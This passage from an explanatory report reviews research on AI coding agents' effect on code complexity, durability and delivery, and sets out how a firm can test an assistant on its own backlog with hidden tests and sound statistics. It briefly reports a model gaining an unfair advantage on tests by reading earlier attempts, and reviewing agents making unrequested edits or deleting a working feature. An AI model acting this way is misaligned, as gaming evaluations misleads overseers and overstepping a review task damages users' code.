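*change in complexity = e^0.299 − 1 = 1.349 − 1 = 34.9%*

The researchers analysed those projects separately from projects that already had configuration files for an AI editor such as Cursor. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

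| | No earlier sign of AI (401 projects) | Earlier sign of an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Comments, as a share of lines | +4%* | +22% |

Only the projects that were new to AI sped up overall. Those already using AI editors had a small increase in activity when they adopted an agent, but by the sixth month they were making about 35% fewer commits than expected. The editors may have already given them most of the possible speedup. But these projects were also much better known, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68, and a popular project may not be able to review changes as fast as an agent can write them. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer on such a project could feel that an agent helps her finish tasks sooner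 even though the project as a whole gets no faster.

The rise in warnings was about the same size in both groups. It was statistically significant only in the first group, but the second was much smaller and had just 73 comparison projects, so its estimate is imprecise. The lack of a significant result in the second group is therefore not evidence that experienced AI users avoided the problem.

Part of the 43% rise in complexity may have begun before the projects adopted agents, perhaps with their AI editors. Two months before their first agent-written pull request, the projects with AI editors were already significantly more complex than expected from the comparison projects. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences concerning, although they do not see a sustained drift between the groups.

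The agent study's three authors all worked on the Cursor study too, and both studies use the same main method. The studies agree about complexity, but their agreement is weaker evidence because it depends on a choice that determined the result in the Cursor data.

A different design would avoid guessing how projects that adopted AI would have developed without it. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to give agents old issues from a collection of 450 open-source projects, with the code restored to its state before the human fix. They will then use static analysis to compare the technical debt in the agents' fixes and the human ones. They have published the plan but no results. All the human fixes will date from before 2021, so AI almost certainly did not write them. However, today's models may have been trained on those fixes, one of the problems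 OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

### Do written instructions help?

Many teams write instructions for their agents in files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. For the billing website, a team might use such a file to tell the agent to use the shared function for formatting amounts and to check that a customer owns an invoice before showing it. The agent reads the file when it starts work, so nobody has to repeat the rules in every request.

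In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sorted the projects from the previous study by whether they contained files of this kind, including settings for AI tools. Their main comparison was based on projects that had not used an AI editor before. The project counts in the table follow from other figures in the paper.

| Change after adopting agents | No instruction files (214 projects) | Instruction files (182 projects) |
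|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of all lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instruction files added more code than projects without them, but their complexity rose only about half as much. The study does not show that the files caused the difference, and it presents the result as a hypothesis to test. The result is consistent with SlopCodeBench, where asking agents for cleaner code made complexity less concentrated in large functions.

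The most serious problem is timing. The researchers looked for instruction files in November 2025, months after most of the projects had adopted agents. Only about seven of the 182 projects with files (3.8%) had added one before the month they adopted agents. Most of the others worked without written instructions at first, for a period the study does not report. Some may have added instructions because the agents' code was causing trouble. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit of instructions.

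Teams that write instructions for the AI may also review code more strictly, test more or pay for better models, and any of these could keep complexity down. The projects with instruction files were also more popular and more active to begin with.

Chance is another possibility. On the logarithmic scale, the two estimates for complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. Treating them as independent gives

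*difference = 0.423 − 0.236 = 0.187*

*standard error = √(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.141*

The difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. This calculation is rough because the two groups share comparison projects. When the researchers included projects that had used AI editors before, the gap in complexity shrank to 54% versus 36%, and the gap in warnings nearly vanished.

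Instructions take little effort to write, so a team might reasonably try them on this evidence, but it would also have to keep them up to date. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined 441 private code repositories from 27 companies and found that teams had never changed 74% of their AI instruction and settings files after adding them. If the billing firm's file still has an instruction to put a pound sign in front of every amount after the firm starts to bill in euros, the agent may follow it and bring the old bug back. The study does not report quality for the company repositories, so its results on complexity and warnings apply only to open-source projects.

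### How long agents' code lasts

Another way to judge code from a project's history is to measure how long it survives before somebody changes or deletes it. If developers soon had to rewrite most of what agents produced, their first impression that it worked would be weaker evidence of its quality. Published findings differ on whether agents' code lasts as long as human code.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, investigated whether the disagreement comes from the code or from how researchers measure it. They tracked 854,139 lines of code until the end of 2025. The lines had been added by the end of July that year, in 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 open-source projects. They then analysed the same data in 88 ways, each of which a reasonable researcher might have chosen.

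Each result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' code and human code are to change at any given moment. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.5 means agents' code is 50% more likely to change, and 0.8 means it is 20% less likely. The table shows four results for Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to.

| What the researchers counted | Hazard ratio for Devin's code | 95% interval |
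|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each line once, leaving out one pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each pull request once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of neighbouring lines once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

The pull request left out in the second row added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all of Devin's code in the data. Developers changed fewer than 5% of those lines, so this pull request made Devin's code as a whole look durable.

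The next choice is whether to treat every line as independent evidence when estimating uncertainty. A simple analysis does, but one commit can change many lines at once. In one project, a developer restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check. Counting that one decision as 128 makes the result look far more certain than it is. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code from all the projects found that Devin's code changed sooner. When the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together, 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

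None of the 22 analyses found a difference when they compared code only within the same project. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so this comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly threefold or more.

Results were more consistent for the agents that developers supervise more closely, which are Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. In 24 of 44 analyses, their code went unchanged for longer than human code, and in one it changed sooner. Copilot accounts for most of the effect.

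Some ways of tracking lines also record changes that never happened. If a developer inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one. A method that identifies lines by their position can count this as a rewrite of the whole file. When Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand, they estimated that 36% of the changes reported by a position-based method were real. A method that follows each line as it moves was right about 99% of the time.

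Automatically generated files cause a different error, because all their lines may change at once each time a project rebuilds them. In this data, nearly all generated lines were in human pull requests, and most were in a single file. With these lines included, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with 25% without them, which made agents' code look much more durable by comparison.

### Changed code need not be bad code

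How long AI-written code survives is a poor measure of its quality unless researchers also know why people changed it. Suppose an agent writes an export for a billing firm, and the export correctly prints a pound sign. When the firm starts to charge in euros, somebody has to change the lines that print it. If the firm later drops the export, all of its code disappears, including the parts that worked. Meanwhile, code that lacks a permission check could survive for years because nobody notices the problem.

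Rahman and colleagues used three AI models to classify the purpose of 5,303 commits that changed the code, and corrected the results for the models' errors. About one commit in four fixed a defect, whether the original code came from Devin, a supervised agent or a person. The rest mostly added features or improved code that already worked. In a sample of 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code, 14 were part of the same work as the original pull request, such as the next step of a feature.

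Even identifying a bug fix is difficult. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines has a title beginning "fix:", so a simple keyword search would count it as a bug fix, although it corrected no fault in the program's behavior.

This uncertainty affects other studies that measure defects. Rahman and colleagues recount that Xia and Miller found agents' code 49% more likely to need corrective changes at any given moment. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, they estimated that agents' code was 32% less likely to need them using mainly keyword-based labels, and 37% more likely using labels from AI models. Neither estimate was statistically significant. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days were 62% higher for agents' pull requests than for human ones. Rahman and colleagues could not test that result because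 their data did not identify the same kind of fix.

### Bug reports, tests and builds

Fang and colleagues looked for signs of defects in whole projects. They compared 608 projects before and after the first saved AI chat.

| Average per project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Issues labelled as bugs | 0.2 | 0.1 |
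| Share of commits that touch tests | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Share of automatic checks that fail | 29.1% | 27.4% |

The share of bug fixes rose mainly because total commits fell. After allowing for each project's trend, the researchers found no reliable worsening in any of the measures of bugs, tests or automatic checks. But the average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days.

The steady count of bug reports is some reassurance that adopting AI did not lead to an obvious wave of bugs, but the study had no comparison group. It also covered mostly tiny projects, with an average of 1.4 active contributors before adoption. Such projects may have few users to report faults, so a steady count is weak evidence that their code has few faults. In an accompanying survey of 25 developers, respondents considered other people's AI-written code harder to maintain than their own. They can't all be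 right, but each may find their own code easier to maintain because they know it better.

Data from build systems covers larger teams. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses data from the company's own service, which automatically builds and tests code whenever developers change it. CircleCI sells this service, so it has an interest in presenting AI-written code as a problem that better checking can solve.

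Teams usually build a new feature in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, then merge it into the main branch, from which they release the product. According to CircleCI (2026), the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches and fell 7% on the main branch. In February, CircleCI put the success rate of main-branch runs at 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. The typical team needed 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year before.

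Some of these measures have since improved. CircleCI (2026) reports that the success rate reached 76.7% in the second quarter, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a later article in the company's newsletter, covers more than 22 million runs from August 2026. It reports that main-branch success has recovered from its low and that teams now repair broken main branches sooner. Better models may have contributed, or teams may have learned to check AI-written code before merging it. The figures don't separate AI-written code from human code, so they can't show which explanation is right.

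A failed run can also be a good sign, because it means the tests caught something before release. If a team deletes a strict test, its success rate may rise while its software gets worse. The invoice export would have counted as a success, since none of the firm's tests included a name with a comma or another customer's number.

Delivery has not sped up to match. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch processes active on a typical day has grown by 40%, against 17% on main branches, and the median one on a main branch still runs about 1.7 times a day. Confident Commit explains the cost of unfinished work with Little's law, which applies to any stable process:

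*average time per change = changes in progress / changes finished per week*

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes two weeks, on average, to finish each one. If AI agents let the team have 40 in progress but it still finishes only 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. The developers may feel much more productive because they have twice as much work under way, but customers wait twice as long for each feature.

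CircleCI describes the busiest 5% of teams as an exception, because they have also increased their activity on the main branch. But Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that, according to CircleCI's annual report, this group's automated runs took an average of six seconds. Few substantial programs can be built and tested in that time, so these teams may not be a useful model for others.

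## How to test a coding assistant on one's own work

Most published results concern older models and other people's projects, so a team that wants to know how well its current assistant handles its own code has to measure that itself. Suppose the firm with the billing website does this. It has eight developers and a long backlog of small jobs.

### Choosing tasks and writing tests

The firm first draws 60 tasks from the backlog, before anyone knows which ones the assistant will do. Otherwise, developers would tend to pick tasks that suit the assistant. Domenic Denicola, an open-source maintainer who took part in a METR trial, had to list possible tasks in advance for the same reason, and came up with 19.

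The tasks should be chosen at random. A set of past failures would make the assistant's success rate look worse than it is on everyday work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is good advice for improving an agent but not for measuring its everyday success rate. The tasks should also cover every part of the product, because one tool can beat another on tasks from a single code repository and still lose overall (Huang, 2026, *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*).

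Next, somebody who won't do the task writes down its requirements and turns them into hidden tests. For the invoice export, one test would use a customer name with a comma and another would request a different customer's invoices. Tests based on one finished solution tend to reject other correct ones, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Anthropic suggests checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a solution and that a known working solution passes every test. It also recommends that the task description cover everything the tests check. The firm could make an exception for rules that appear only in its project documentation, since it would expect a new employee to look them up. Every task should get the same level of detail, because detailed specifications can change both the code and people's confidence in it.

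The firm then fixes the model version, its reasoning setting, the instruction files, the time and money limits, and the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success, a developer who may try three times will succeed at least once in 1 − 0.25³ = 98% of cases. To measure one-shot success, the firm should therefore count only the first attempt. Each attempt should also start from a clean copy of the project, because Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts. If a new model comes out halfway through, the firm should finish the test with the old one and then rerun the tasks on the new one.

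### Running the trial

The firm randomly assigns 40 tasks to the assistant and 20 to developers working without AI. It needs the human-written changes as a baseline, because its reviewers may be strict with everyone. In METR's experiment, maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes. If developers refuse to work without AI, as many did in METR's second trial, the firm can use changes from before it adopted AI, though reviewers may recognise some of them.

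When a developer considers a change finished, she writes down how likely she thinks it is to pass every hidden test. She does this before any grading, because it is hard to recall an estimate accurately after seeing the result.

Reviewers then judge each change without knowing who or what wrote it. Someone must first remove author names and the agent's signature, and rewrite the descriptions in a common style. Reviewers may still recognise AI-written code, so the firm should ask them to guess the source after judging each change. If they guess much better than chance, the review was not really blind.

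Reviewers also need shared criteria. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three Google engineers judge 52 AI-written bug fixes that had passed the tests. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

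Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on 80% of changes and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. When each engineer used criteria they had written themselves, kappa was 0.31. Three new reviewers who shared one carefully written list of criteria for each bug reached 0.66.

Reviewers should keep their verdicts simple. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan recommends pass or fail over a five-point scale because it is hard to get people to use the scale consistently. Reviewers should also write down their reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of rejected agent pull requests, which makes those rejections hard to learn from.

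A few weeks later, the firm asks developers to extend some of the AI-written and human-written changes that passed, giving each developer code that somebody else worked on. Eight people are too few to measure a modest difference in working time, since even Borg and colleagues' 75 participants were too few. The firm will learn more by rerunning the old hidden tests and asking the developers what made the code hard to change.

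### What 40 tasks can show

Suppose that 30 of the assistant's 40 changes pass every hidden test. The measured success rate is 75%, but another 40 tasks from the same backlog would probably give a somewhat different figure. With *p* for the measured rate, *n* for the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

*interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

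For 30 out of 40, this is about 60% to 86%. If the developers' predictions averaged 90%, the calibration gap is

*90% − 75% = +15 percentage points*

The prediction lies outside the interval, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 90%, 30 or fewer passes out of 40 would occur only about once in 200 repeats of the test.

The individual predictions contain more information. Suppose they averaged 92% for the 30 changes that passed and 84% for the 10 that failed. The developers were slightly less confident about the faulty code, but the difference was far too small to show which changes needed another look.

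The human baseline is less precise because it has only 20 tasks. If 17 of those pass, the pass rate is 85%, with an interval from 64% to 95%. This interval overlaps widely with the assistant's, so the firm can't conclude that its developers write more reliable code than the assistant. It has better evidence that its developers overestimate the assistant.

More tasks narrow the interval slowly. With 15 passes out of 20 tasks, it would run from 53% to 89%. It would take about 160 tasks to get an interval half as wide as the one from 40.

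Five successes in a row are much weaker evidence. Even if someone chose the five tasks in advance, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 57% to 100%. An assistant that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding on all five. If ten developers each give such an assistant five tasks, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them sees five successes, and a developer who does is the most likely to tell others about the result.

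The more familiar formula for an interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails badly here. For five successes out of five, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that these error bars are unreliable for small sets of tasks and recommends other methods.

### Comparing two similar tools

Suppose the firm is choosing between two agents with true success rates of 80% and 75%. If each gets its own set of tasks, the firm needs about 1,100 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

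Giving both agents the same tasks is more efficient, because neither can get an easier set. This is simple when agents work alone, since each can start from a clean copy. A person guiding the second agent would remember the first attempt, so a different developer should do it. The results for 40 tasks might look like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 28 | 4 |
| A fails | 2 | 6 |

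Agent A passed 32 tasks and agent B passed 30, but only the six tasks on which their results differ help show which is better. A passed four of those and B passed two, which is about as surprising as getting four heads in six coin tosses. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for such comparisons, which here runs from 8 percentage points in B's favour to 18 in A's.

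If the agents' results differ on 15% of tasks, the firm would need about 470 shared tasks to detect a five-point difference reliably. That takes less than half as many attempts as giving each agent a separate set of tasks, but still far too many for eight developers. Even large benchmarks can fail to separate similar agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of related coding-agent versions on 250 tasks, and for 11 pairs the tests did not show which version was better.

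Huang advises deciding beforehand how large an improvement would justify choosing one system over another, and leaving a comparison unresolved when the evidence is too weak. The firm might decide to switch only for a 20-point gain, which it could detect by giving both agents the same 60 or so tasks, if their results differed on 30% of them. If the result is unclear, it can choose the cheaper agent. It should also pick its statistical test in advance. In one close comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one common test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

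### Randomising tasks or people

The firm's trial randomises tasks, so each developer does some with the assistant and some without. A fast developer therefore shortens the times both with and without it. The firm could instead randomise people, so that four developers use AI for everything and four never use it. But if the two fastest developers are assigned to the same group, the result may mostly reflect their speed.

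A standard formula shows the cost. If *n* tasks come from developers who each do *m* of them, and *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between developers, then

*effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

With eight developers, five tasks each and *r* = 0.25, the 40 tasks provide only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Randomising people rather than tasks lets developers settle into one way of working, without wondering before each task whether they will be allowed to use the assistant. METR expects this design to reduce the problem of developers withholding tasks, but to make those who dislike working without AI even less likely to join. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks that developers do not choose themselves.

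For a team of eight, randomising tasks is usually better, as long as someone other than the developers draws them from the backlog so that developers can't hold any back. If developers normally run several agents at once, the firm can randomise batches of three or four tasks instead.

### Counting work when several agents run at once

Suppose a developer starts three agents at nine o'clock and all three finish by noon. She spends 80 minutes in total writing instructions and reading code. Two of the three changes later pass the hidden tests and the review. Adding up the agents' running times gives nine hours, which doesn't describe anybody's morning. There are three better measures:

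| Measure | Result | What the firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 hours | How long a customer waits |
| Attention | 80 minutes | How much of her day the work takes |
| Finished work | 2 changes | How much gets done |

Dividing the time she spent attending to the work by the number of accepted changes gives 40 minutes per change, including the time she lost on the failed one. This is probably the best single figure for deciding whether the assistant saves labour. The firm can estimate attention from agent records by counting ten-minute windows, as METR did, and counting each window once however many agents were running. Developers should also record the time they spend reading.

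Finished work needs a measure that people can't inflate. Shore rejects both lines of code and pull requests in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, since an engineer or an AI can make a pull request ten lines long or ten thousand. Counting only tasks from the original list avoids this problem and leaves out jobs that people do only because AI makes them easy. METR found that such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time that eight pull requests by one of its staff would have taken without AI.

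Shore also advises using the figures to judge a way of working, never a person or team. If developers think a high pass rate will help their careers, they have a reason to argue for easier tasks and tests.

### Letting a model do the reviewing

Blind review by colleagues takes time, so a firm might have another AI model grade the changes against written criteria instead. Whether this works depends on the criteria and on how the firm uses the grades.

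The Google team's study tested such a reviewer, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 115 bug fixes that had already passed a test. Three engineers judged each fix and discussed any disagreements until they settled on a verdict. The model's agreement with these verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.57, or 0.75 on the fixes where the engineers had agreed from the start. It accepted 41 of the 44 good fixes but also 22 of the 71 bad ones, so 94% of its rejections were right but only 65% of its approvals were.

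In that study, an AI model also drafted the criteria, and people corrected them. With the uncorrected drafts, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.38, mainly because the drafts copied details of one known solution, which led the reviewer to reject other good ones. Even with good criteria, the model's most common mistakes were overlooking a requirement and disagreeing with the engineers about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. People made the same kinds of mistakes, and 14 of the model's 22 wrong approvals were for fixes the engineers had also disagreed about.

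AI reviewers seem to be better at checking explicit rules. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model that checked whether programs broke stated requirements agreed with human experts 85% of the time (kappa 0.71).

Newer models still approve a lot of faulty code when they can't run it. Li showed three models problem descriptions with fixes proposed by 35 coding agents, and compared the models' verdicts with test results. For the typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the fixes that failed their tests and rejected 22% of those that passed. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of the failing fixes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct code, so a few of these approvals may have been right.

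An AI reviewer can report a success rate close to the true one even when many of its verdicts are wrong. On the firm's 40 changes, a reviewer with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would accept about 23 of the 30 good ones and 4 of the 10 bad ones. It would report a success rate of 68%, fairly close to the true 75%, despite misjudging 11 changes.

The reviewers' errors also depend on which agent wrote the code. In Li's data, the reviewers were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent, even on the same task. One new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the old one on the tests, but GPT-6 Sol scored it almost 10 points higher. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore get higher scores from its AI reviewer without any improvement in the code.

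Irrelevant information can change a verdict too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording around the code. When a GPT-based reviewer compared tests, adding a distraction to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 77% to 63%.

### Checking an automated reviewer before relying on it

The firm can check an AI reviewer against its own developers' verdicts. Two developers label a set of recent changes as good or bad without seeing the model's answers and settle any disagreements. The firm then counts separately how often the model accepts a bad change and how often it rejects a good one. Overall agreement can hide wrongly accepted changes, because if 90% of the changes are good, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with the developers 90% of the time.

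The test set should include many bad changes, because a small number gives an imprecise error rate. If the model wrongly accepts 2 out of 20 bad changes, the measured error rate is 10%, but the confidence interval runs from 3% to 30%. The trial produced only 10 failures, so the firm may have to create more by damaging good code, such as by deleting the ownership check from a correct invoice export. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the firm should report results for the two kinds separately.

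The test also needs correct changes, to see whether the model invents problems. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unnecessary edits in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. A reviewing agent should therefore report problems and leave the editing to someone else.

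Compilers and tests should run before any AI review, because they catch some errors better than a model does. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), an AI reviewer accepted no bad solutions when tested on 292 human-labelled cases. But it later accepted four of the five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure.

Repeating some reviews shows whether the model's verdicts are stable. When the model compares two changes, the firm should also swap their order. Anthropic suggests letting the model answer "Unknown" and grading each aspect of quality in a separate request.

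A good result on one set of labels may not last, so the firm should have a person relabel fresh cases whenever it changes the reviewer or the agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to identify pull requests that repaired earlier ones, then had a person relabel 100 fresh cases. The person agreed with 54 of the 60 that the model had called direct fixes. When Li corrected a new agent's scores using error rates measured on the previous version, the average error in the comparison between the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

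On current evidence, an AI reviewer is most useful for finding problems before a person reviews the code, and its approval shouldn't replace that review. Even then, its help may be limited. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems, but not additional serious ones, and didn't save them time.

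### What informal trials are good for

Many decisions don't justify a formal trial with 60 tasks and a set of hidden tests. A developer can try a new model on her own work and form an opinion within a morning, while a formal trial may finish after a newer model is out. She also tests the model on the firm's real code, including its oddities.

Anthropic's engineers, who build Claude Code, argue for formal tests in one article but write that teams can get "surprisingly far" at first by testing manually, using their own product and relying on intuition. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users, and formal tests came later. In the engineers' experience, the informal approach stops working when users complain that an agent has got worse and the team can't tell whether it has.

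An experienced user also notices things that nobody wrote a test for, such as an export that takes twenty seconds or an unrelated file that the agent rewrote. People who look closely can find faults in the tests too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench until an Anthropic researcher noticed, among other problems, that it rejected the answer 96.12 because the answer key listed 96.124991. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

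Users may also disagree with a benchmark because they want something other than what it measures. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, mostly technical users, and 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had AI models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a simulated beginner, one model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows only that preferences can depend on the user, not how good real users' judgment is.

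A single success is also evidence that a tool can do something, as METR notes, though it is weak evidence of how often the tool will succeed. An informal trial is therefore enough for a developer to make easily reversed decisions, such as whether to use a tool for a month, which of two assistants she prefers, whether a prototype is worth showing to a customer, or whether to rule out a tool that keeps failing at routine work.

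Testing a coding assistant on one's own work isn't enough to justify reviewing AI-written code less carefully, letting an agent change code that controls access to customers' data, or cutting staff because of an expected gain in speed. Those decisions depend on how often the tool fails and on failures that a user may not see.

The two approaches work well together. Denicola wrote a report on each of the 19 jobs, describing what the work was like with or without AI. If the firm's developers keep similar notes, each unexpected fault they record can become a hidden test in the next trial.
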